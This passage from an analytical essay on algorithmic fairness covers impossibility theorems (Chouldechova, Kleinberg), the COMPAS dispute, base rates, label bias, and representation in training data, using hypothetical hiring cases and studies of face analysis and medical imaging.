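where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. The two terms in brackets give the cost of leaving out qualified members of the first group and of adding unqualified members of the second, and the formula takes the cheaper option.

Case B has 600 men and 400 women, of whom 400 are licensed and 600 are not. Setting λ to 1.5 makes every mistake count equally. The limit is then 1 − 1 × 0.25, or 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. This matches the minimum loss of 10 points that follows from Kamiran and Calders's proof. If the firm's model is no more than 90% accurate, the firm can't claim that equal selection rates must make the model less accurate. At 95% accuracy, the selection rates for men and women must differ by at least 12.5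 points.

Laufer and colleagues think this limit will rarely help a firm in court, because few real models are accurate enough to reach it. But the formula only shows that a suitable selection exists. Constructing that selection requires already knowing who is licensed, and a model trained in the ordinary way may not come close to it. Finding the smallest possible gap is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, although a firm with full information could get very close to that minimum.

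The calculation uses only the rows in the file, so it gives the same answer in Case A. Correctly selecting all 500 qualified applicants leaves no gap and scores 90% against the managers' decisions. Adding 100 unqualified women to the 400 people the firm hired gives the same results. Nothing in the file distinguishes the two selections, so a search could return either. If the firm's existing model scored 95%, the search would reject both as less accurate.

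Lenders do accept some loss of accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that they often consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the original model. Even an alternative that is no less accurate can leave some people worse off. Although 50 licensed men had no special claim to Model 1, which was partly a product of chance, they lose their places if the firm switches to Model 2.

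### When base rates truly differ

Suppose the firm in Case B adds a column for the licence. Its model is now perfectly accurate and selects 300 men and 100 women. Equal opportunity requires no adjustment, because every licensed applicant passes. No other selection would be as accurate, since it would include someone unlicensed or leave out someone licensed. Adding 20 unlicensed women would reduce the gap in selection rates from 25 points to 20, but would lower accuracy by two points.

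Separate cut-offs and the search for alternatives therefore address errors that fall more heavily on one group. Such errors are a large part of the problem in practice, because most models predict imperfectly. But neither method can remove a difference in base rates, and such a difference also provably prevents an imperfect model from satisfying several fairness measures at once.

A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing what the model predicts. Upturn describes research on models that select American taxpayers for audit. Models that predicted whether people had underpaid selected a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income taxpayers. When the researchers predicted how much people had underpaid, the selection shifted towards higher earners and white taxpayers. The tax authority doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

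The firm could similarly look for applicants who can earn the licence within a year, if it can wait that long and pay for the training. If the work legally requires a licence from the first day, the firm has to either accept the gap or select women who can't yet do the job.

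## What the impossibility theorems prove

The theorems on conflicting fairness measures grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that it was not. Each side used a reasonable measure of fairness, and within a year researchers had proved that no realistic score could satisfy both measures in that population.

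### The dispute over COMPAS

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and searched criminal records for new arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above, the developer's "medium" and "high" categories, as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
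|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's complaint was about the two rows on errors. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score.

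Northpointe relied on predictive parity (the last row). A higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The company called the gap in error rates a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but replied that COMPAS had put too many there. It placed 59% of Black defendants in that category although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants although 39% reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being treated as likely to.

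### One equation behind both findings

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the two findings with one equation. It has four terms, and "selects" here means giving someone a higher-risk score or, in the firm's case, a place on the shortlist:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive (will reoffend, or holds the licence).
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are truly positive. Predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups.
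- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of truly positive people whom the model misses. Equal opportunity requires this to be equal.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of truly negative people whom the model selects by mistake.

A group of N people contains pN true positives, of whom the model selects (1 − FNR)pN. For each of these correct selections there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who are truly negative gives

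FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or selects nobody who is truly positive. This follows from how the rates are defined, so it holds for any model and for any human judge, even one who decides at random.

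In Broward County, the odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Northpointe was right that some imbalance was unavoidable, but the equation did not require false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that, among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds white defendants had of getting a higher-risk score. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so these factors explained only part of the gap.

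ProPublica's dataset also contained a mistake that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake distorted the predictive values, which depend on the proportion of people who reoffended. It had little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

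In Case B, half of the men and a quarter of the women hold the licence. Suppose again that the software must estimate who does, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both sexes. For men, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For women, p/(1 − p) is only a third, so the rate is 6.7%. The firm therefore shortlists 60 of the 300 unlicensed men and 20 of the 300 unlicensed women, which makes an unlicensed man three times as likely as an unlicensed woman to get an interview he or she isn't qualified for. A false positive benefits the applicant here, but in a bail hearing it can keep someone in jail, so the higher false positive rate helps the group with the higher base rate in hiring and hurts it in bail decisions.

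The firm can move the inequality, but only to another measure.

| What the firm keeps equal | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | What becomes unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 240 licensed, 60 unlicensed | 80 licensed, 20 unlicensed | FPR: 20% against 6.7% |
| PPV and FPR | 80 licensed, 20 unlicensed | 80 licensed, 20 unlicensed | FNR: 73% against 20% |
| FPR and FNR | 240 licensed, 60 unlicensed | 80 licensed, 60 unlicensed | PPV: 80% against 57% |

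The middle row is hard to defend because it takes interviews away from 160 licensed men without giving any of them to women. Chouldechova found much the same for COMPAS, where matching the false positive rates at equal PPV would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks letting PPV differ may be the best choice in some settings. The last row does this for the firm, but a recruiter who knew the figures would then have a reason to give a woman's shortlisting less weight than a man's.

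### The theorem on scores and its two exceptions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so it means what it says for both men and women.
- People who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
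- People who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that among people given a 70% risk, about 70% in each group have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

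The proof is short enough to run on Case B. Let x be the average score of unlicensed applicants and y the average score of licensed ones. The second and third conditions make x and y the same for both sexes. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of licence holders in it. This gives one equation for each sex:

men: 300x + 300y = 300

women: 300x + 100y = 100

If x is the average score of unlicensed applicants and y is the average score of licensed applicants, the men's equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the women's to 3x + y = 1, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Every unlicensed applicant therefore scores zero and every licensed applicant scores 100%, which is perfect prediction. If 200 of the women held the licence, their equation would be 200x + 200y = 200, the same as the men's, and any two averages that add to 1 would satisfy it.

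Equal base rates make equality possible but don't guarantee it. In Case C both sexes have the same base rate, but a model trained on only 40 women could still make more mistakes about them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Both the exact and approximate results apply to human decision-makers as much as to software.

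Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures too. If a model has the same error rates for both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the share of qualified people it selects and the share of unqualified people it selects. For the last row of the table above, that is 25 points × (0.8 − 0.2), or 15 points. When base rates differ, the gap closes only if the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends checking whether base rates differ before enforcing or relying on demographic parity.

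*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers each pairing of equal selection, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in both groups, when the groups have different base rates. A score can combine equal selection with equal error rates only if it is useless. It can combine equal error rates with the same meaning in both groups only if it is perfect, and it can never combine equal selection with the same meaning in both groups.

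A law that required systems to be unbiased on every measure would thus rule out every imperfect system wherever base rates differ. The AI Act doesn't do this, since it names no measure, but that leaves room for the "fairness hacking" Meding warns of, where a developer picks whichever measure makes the system look fair.

### What follows for training data

These theorems are about scores and decisions, not datasets. A file of applicants has no false positive rate, because only a score or a decision can be wrong about someone. Kleinberg and colleagues take the labels as given, "regardless of where they came from", and the base rate in Chouldechova's equation is the share of positives in the labels. The theorems therefore describe what happens to decisions when base rates differ, and don't prove that data cannot be both representative and unbiased. Whether changing the data helps depends on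 why the base rates differ.

In Case A, the base rates differ only in the hiring records. The "hired" column puts them at 50% for men and 25% for women, but half of each group was qualified. Once a reviewer has corrected the 100 wrong rejections, the first exception applies. A model with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both sexes would select 240 qualified and 60 unqualified men, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified women. Both sexes would then have a false positive rate of 20% and a selection rate of 50%, so they would be equal on every measure.

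If an auditor checked this same model against the managers' old labels, and the managers' mistakes were unrelated to the model's, about 80 of the 160 qualified women it selects would carry the label "rejected". Only 40% of the women it selects would count as qualified by those labels, compared with 80% of the men, and the false positive rate for women would be 40% instead of 20%. A model that treats the sexes alike would appear to favour women. The auditor might even blame the theorems for the imbalance, though wrong labels caused it.

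*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues in general terms that the conflict between fairness measures disappears in a normatively desired world, where the outcome no longer depends on the protected characteristic. In Case A, the real world already meets that condition, and the correction only reveals this. In Case B, the outcome does depend on the protected characteristic among the firm's applicants.

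Reweighing the file in Case B gives both sexes an apparent base rate of 40%. Suppose the firm's model, trained on the reweighed file, finds 80% of the licence holders of each sex and wrongly selects 20% of everyone else. Reweighing changes how much each kind of record counts, but not how the model treats it. These two rates therefore also apply to real applicants, but the other measures do not.

| | Reweighed file: men | Reweighed file: women | Real applicants: men | Real applicants: women |
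|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed people selected | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unlicensed people selected | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selected people who hold the licence | 73% | 73% | 80% | 57% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 44% | 50% | 35% |

The model passes every test on the reweighed data but fails both predictive parity and demographic parity among the people who apply. Even if the firm alters the training data, it has good reason to keep the test data representative, because testing on reweighed data would hide these failures.

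There is some evidence of this in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The result appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from an audit study. In such studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. They are therefore testing for unequal treatment of similar people, which is closer to Case A than to Case B. Still, the finding supports the narrower point that altered data cannot be used to verify their own fairness.

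A developer could also alter the features so that they don't reveal an applicant's sex. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this can't be a complete solution. If base rates differ between groups, features that carry no information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, carry no information about the outcome either. Removing only some of the group information keeps some predictive power, but the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness the developer must give up to keep a given amount of predictive power.

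The main theorem states that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal, as in the corrected file of Case A. Each test compares the groups on one quantity, such as the share selected, and two groups can match on any number of quantities and still differ on another. The firm might select men and women at equal rates, with equal errors, and still reject nearly every woman who had taken a career break. However, the theorem defines fairness very strictly, so that any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, even one that nobody would object to.

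### An assumption that the data cannot test

The answers for Case A and Case B both depend on the true base rates, which the firm cannot learn from its file. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides a mathematical framework for this gap between the truth and the recorded data. Its "construct space" contains the qualities on which one would like to base a decision, such as knowledge of the job. The "observed space" contains what was recorded, such as years of experience, and the "decision space" contains the outcomes. An algorithm maps the observed space to the decision space, but whether it is fair depends on how the construct space relates to the decision space.

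Any claim about that relation requires an assumption about the construct space. One can assume that the records are accurate ("what you see is what you get") or that the groups are nearly alike whatever the records show ("we're all equal").

Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of method. If the records are trustworthy, a rule that gives similar scores to people with similar records also treats truly similar people similarly. A yes-or-no decision can't quite do this, because some nearly identical people will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them equal results does not discriminate. But if the groups differ, equal results discriminate against the group that performs better, since its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

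The assumption "we're all equal" is true of ability in Case A, and the assumption "what you see is what you get" is true of licences in Case B. The firm's rows are the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to test either assumption.

The framework is less helpful where it treats two readings of "we're all equal" as a single axiom. Friedler and colleagues allow it to mean either that the groups don't differ, or that they do but decision-makers should act as if they didn't, because the difference came from circumstances outside people's control. They combine the two because the mathematics is the same, but the distinction matters for training data. The first reading is a factual claim, and it is false in Case B. The second is a moral claim that might be right in Case B, but accepting it doesn't give a licence to anyone who lacks one. Friedler and colleagues do connect the choice to timing,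 following the economist John Roemer, who asked up to what point in a person's life society should level the playing field. A college, for example, might judge applicants on what they have achieved by the time they apply, or on the potential they were born with.

The paper also leaves open the possibility of finding out from other evidence. One of its examples cites research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African-American students. Researchers found this by studying the test, and could not have found it in one college's admissions file. Likewise, the firm could review its old applications or consult the licensing register. Some qualities, such as determination, are much harder to check, so conclusions about them depend more on the assumption.

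COMPAS depends on such an assumption too. Its labels record arrests, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the latest figures she had. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong. If the true rates were equal, the theorems would not force any imbalance, and the dispute would be an instance of Case A. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests as reoffending, so they did not disagree on this point.

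### How close to equal a model can get

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people insist on. Chouldechova had already noticed that if the PPV of COMPAS could differ between the groups by five points, the range of possible error rates became quite large. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided FPR, FNR and PPV into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that the equation permits. When the groups had to match exactly, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. When the measures could differ by up to ten points, they found 199,314. With a five-point limit, many combinations remained as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

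They then examined five real datasets, using 32 pairings of a predicted outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For each pairing, they looked for a set of people to select that would keep all three measures nearly equal without lowering the PPV. They found one for 29 of the 32 pairings, at least for some selection sizes.

| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Share of people one can select |
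|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (United States) | Women, men | 44%, 49% | Any |
| Travel time to work (United States) | Four racial groups | From 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk (Bangladesh) | Men, women | 45%, 90% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam (Ukraine) | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% | None |

The difficulty of reaching equality depends on the level of the base rates as well as the gap between them. The gaps in the second and fourth rows are similar, but equality is much easier to reach when the rates are near 50%. Short lists and accurate models also help. Dividing people into more groups, such as by sex and race together, makes equality harder because the largest gap in base rates can only stay the same or grow.

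In Case B the gap is 25 points, and the result depends on how accurate the model is. If it shortlists 240 licensed and 60 unlicensed men, as before, then staying within five points means shortlisting at most 85 licensed women and at least 45 unlicensed ones. At most 65% of the shortlisted women would then hold the licence, compared with 80% of the shortlisted men, so no selection can keep every measure within five points. A more accurate model might shortlist 240 licensed and only 27 unlicensed men. Shortlisting 85 licensed and 15 unlicensed women would then keep every measure within five points.

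This is encouraging, but Bell and colleagues searched for suitable selections using the true outcomes, which a firm doesn't have when it decides. They acknowledge that finding a model that makes such a selection is a separate problem. A margin in percentage points can also make a short list look fairer than it is. If a firm selects few people, both false positive rates may be tiny, and 4% and 8% count as nearly equal although one is double the other. Bell and colleagues' three measures also leave out demographic parity. In the successful version of Case B, the firm still shortlists 45% of the men and 25% of the women.

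Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and prove that the total unfairness, suitably weighted, equals

mean squared error × (men's share of the true positives − men's share of the true negatives)

with "men" standing for either of the two groups. The total covers three things, namely the gap in average scores among the truly positive, the same gap among the truly negative, and any miscalibration within groups. They call it the "total unfairness budget". The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows at once, since the budget is zero only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

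The identity holds exactly in the earlier version of Case B, where applicants score 90%, 30% or 10%. The mean squared error is 0.126. Men are 75% of the licensed applicants and 50% of the unlicensed, a difference of 0.25, so the terms must add up to 0.126 × 0.25, or 0.0315. Miscalibration contributes nothing because the scores are accurate for each sex. Licensed men have an average score of 74% and licensed women 52%, a gap of 0.22. Unlicensed men average 26% and unlicensed women 16%, a gap of 0.10. The weights, which reflect the size and mix of each class, are 0.075 for the licensed and 0.15 for the unlicensed, so the weighted gaps add up to 0.22 × 0.075 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0315.

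A developer who narrows one of these gaps without improving accuracy has to widen the other or let the scores become miscalibrated. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness corrections mostly made such trade-offs, and that those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. Asking applicants about the licence would reduce the total to zero.

But the identity measures accuracy against the labels, so in Case A a model that copied the managers perfectly would also have a budget of zero. Demographic parity isn't part of the budget either.

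All of these results assume fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets people respond to the decision rule, which can change how many are truly positive. Equal error rates and predictive parity then become compatible, though sometimes only if the consequences of a decision differ between the groups. In Case B, the useful response would be for more women to train for the licence, similar to the response in Hu and Chen's model of hiring thresholds. Any better terms for women would be subject to the same legal limits.

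## Whether better representation reduces discrimination

The duty to make training data representative rests partly on the expectation that a model will treat a group better if the data contain more of its members. This expectation fits Case C, where most of the women's applications are missing, and experiments support it for some kinds of data, especially images. But experiments also show that wrong labels often do more harm than leaving people out of the data, and that adding people whose labels are wrong can make a model less fair.

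### The evidence from face analysis

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Two standard collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a program could fail often on dark-skinned women and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries.

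| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European photographs were generally sharper, which might have explained the differences. But on the South African photographs, which were of comparable quality and showed people of both skin types, the programs misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women.

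Ceccon and colleagues list *Gender Shades* among the papers behind the belief that under-representation in training data is a main cause of discrimination. *Gender Shades* could not test that belief because the companies whose systems it evaluated had not disclosed their training data. It measured imbalance in the test collections. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested only that facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming associated with darker skin may have been rare in the training data.

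*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the cause by comparing classifiers trained on different collections of faces. Models trained on two existing collections were slightly more accurate overall, but only because they did well on the majority groups. A collection built to fill the gaps between groups produced far more consistent results. This supports representation in the sense of coverage.

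### Removing people compared with changing labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels by adding each fault to existing data. They used eight prediction tasks from seven datasets and identified a disadvantaged group in each. In some runs, they removed 20%, 80% or all of that group's records from the training data. In others, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. For example, a woman who earned more than $50,000 would be labelled as earning less. They left the test data unchanged and ran each version ten times.

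The table shows the equal opportunity gap. A gap of 0.08 means that the share of truly positive people whom the model identifies is eight percentage points higher in the advantaged group.

| Task (disadvantaged group) | No change | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
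| No reoffending, COMPAS data (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Low local crime rate (non-white communities) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment (non-white people) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Good credit risk (people aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest disease on X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin tumour in photographs (dark-skinned people) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

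In the first row, which uses the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, removing 80% of the women hardly changed the gap. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Removing a group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two tasks, chest disease and high income by sex. Other models and fairness measures gave broadly similar results.

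A likely reason is that the features often predict the outcome in similar ways for both groups. If long hours and a degree predict a high income for men and women alike, a model trained only on men will work fairly well for women. But if a group's labels are wrong, the model learns a false pattern about that group, and adding more records with the same errors repeats it.

The firm's file in Case C has lost the records of 90% of the women. If schooling and previous jobs indicate ability in the same way for both sexes, the model may do nearly as well for women as it would with the complete file. However, Ceccon and colleagues removed members of the group without regard to who they were, whereas women who applied online may differ from those who applied on paper. If they do, the 40 remaining rows could mislead the model.

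The experiment is also limited because it measures only the damage from labels that the researchers flipped, not damage from labels that were already wrong in the historical data. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", but they explain in a footnote that they only mean random samples of the original datasets. Those datasets have faults of their own, such as the use of arrests to measure reoffending in the COMPAS data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 0.36 gap for unmarried people came from earlier bias.

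### How proxies direct the harm

A model can apply a false generalization about women only if it can identify which people are women. Ceccon and colleagues tested how well a model can do this by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features. They scored it from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.93 for sex in the income data and almost 1 for sex in the chest X-rays, but only about 0.7 for race in the COMPAS and employment data.

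Flipping every label produced gaps of 0.48 to 0.67 in the four tasks with the strongest proxies, but no significant change in the COMPAS and employment tasks. When proxies are weak, the model can't limit the effect of the flipped labels to one group, so it becomes less likely to give anyone a positive result. In the employment data, it identified fewer of the employed people in both groups. The gap between groups can therefore be small even when the model has become worse for everyone.

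*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same pattern in software that outlines structures in images. When group membership could be identified from the images, label errors mainly harmed the group whose images were mislabeled. Otherwise, the harm could spread to both groups.

The evidence on whether developers should remove proxies is mixed. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the strongest ones from the income data, one at a time, flipped labels widened the gap less. But in the segmentation study, suppressing information about groups worked no better than ordinary training and could cause "leveling down", where results become more equal because the better-off group does worse.

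In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a model to hide group membership can create new bias. They base this on mathematics and on tests with five tabular and two X-ray datasets. They argue that some information about the group is necessary when the group is correlated with the outcome. This is true in Case B, where sex is related to holding the licence. In Case A, the relation exists only in the managers' labels, so removing proxies for sex is better justified.

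### When leaving a group out is fairer

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a group with some wrong labels should be in the training data. They flipped 20% of the group's positive labels and compared a model trained on this data with one trained without the group. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight tasks. They conclude that leaving a group out entirely may be better when its labels are even weakly biased.

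The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests. The difference clearly exceeded the variation between runs only in the marital status task, where the gap was 0.13 smaller. For women in the income data, the difference was 0.01, with a spread of 0.08. On the chest X-rays, leaving women out made the gap slightly larger. The safer conclusion is that including people with faulty labels may not help and sometimes does harm.

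The effect could be large in Case A. If an ideal model that can infer sex learned from the whole file, it would halve women's scores, as the managers did. If it learned only from the 600 men, it would score women correctly, provided that the features mean the same for both sexes. The men-only file would then produce the fairer model, even though it is very unrepresentative of the applicants.

This is a poor reason to delete the women's records. The firm can't tell from its file whether it is in Case A, and in Case B a model trained only on men could overestimate how many women hold the licence. Correcting the 100 wrong labels would stop the model from learning a false pattern and keep whatever it can learn about female applicants from the women's records.

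### A health algorithm with the wrong label

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of these tools using the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

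The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. The scores predicted cost about right for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The scores badly understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain this difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, doctors' attitudes, and distrust of the health system. They calculated that if the algorithm had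 ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Collecting more Black patients' records would not have solved this, since those records would have shown the same low costs. Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted.

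| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the third, although the patients were the same. The third model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

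The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review corrected much less. Doctors could consider the medical records of patients with fairly high scores before deciding whether to enroll them, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest at each score level 26.9%. A firm that relies on recruiters to correct a skewed shortlist may therefore get less correction than it expects.

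The recorded costs were accurate, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the problem. The AI Act's duty to state what data are meant to measure (Article 10(2)(d)) addresses this problem more directly than the requirement that data be representative.

### Sex balance in medical images

Representation matters more in some medical imaging. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100%. They kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease constant, so that only the patients' sex changed.

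Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Models were significantly less accurate for the minority sex than models trained on balanced data, even when that sex made up 25% of the images. Balancing the data did not measurably reduce accuracy for the majority, since a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as one trained only on men. The pattern held for a second dataset and two other types of network. Ceccon and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on chest X-rays, where removing all the women widened the gap from one point to six.

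In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared three public X-ray datasets and found gaps between groups in all of them. The gaps were smallest when the researchers pooled the datasets. But the size of a gap was not significantly related to a group's share of the disease cases, which suggests that representation was only part of the explanation.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the test of sex balance with one image per patient, because some patients had well over 100. They confirmed that the mix of men and women in the training data affects accuracy but found that it does not explain all the gaps. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models tested on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did better on men even when every training image came from a woman. On another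 dataset, CheXpert, they did better on women. If anatomy caused the gap, it should not reverse between datasets, and cropping the breasts out of the images did not close it.

Differences in treatment may partly explain the gaps that Weng and colleagues found. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, and a model may learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in the NIH data, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which would make the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, men and women with pneumothorax had drains at nearly equal rates, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, which would produce more false alarms about men. Both differences fit the direction of the gaps, but that doesn't prove that drains caused them. Adding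 more women to the training data would not remove such a shortcut.

Weng and colleagues also found signs that many images labelled "no finding" show disease. One known cause is that software which extracts labels from doctors' reports can misread "no change from previous" as meaning the patient is healthy. Label errors may therefore cause part of what looks like a representation problem.

Equal numbers are not always necessary either. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a standard model did substantially worse on women when trained only or mainly on men, but equally well on both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the training data. A rule requiring equal numbers of men and women would have excluded the 75% and 95% mixtures.

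### Why a group's share matters only sometimes

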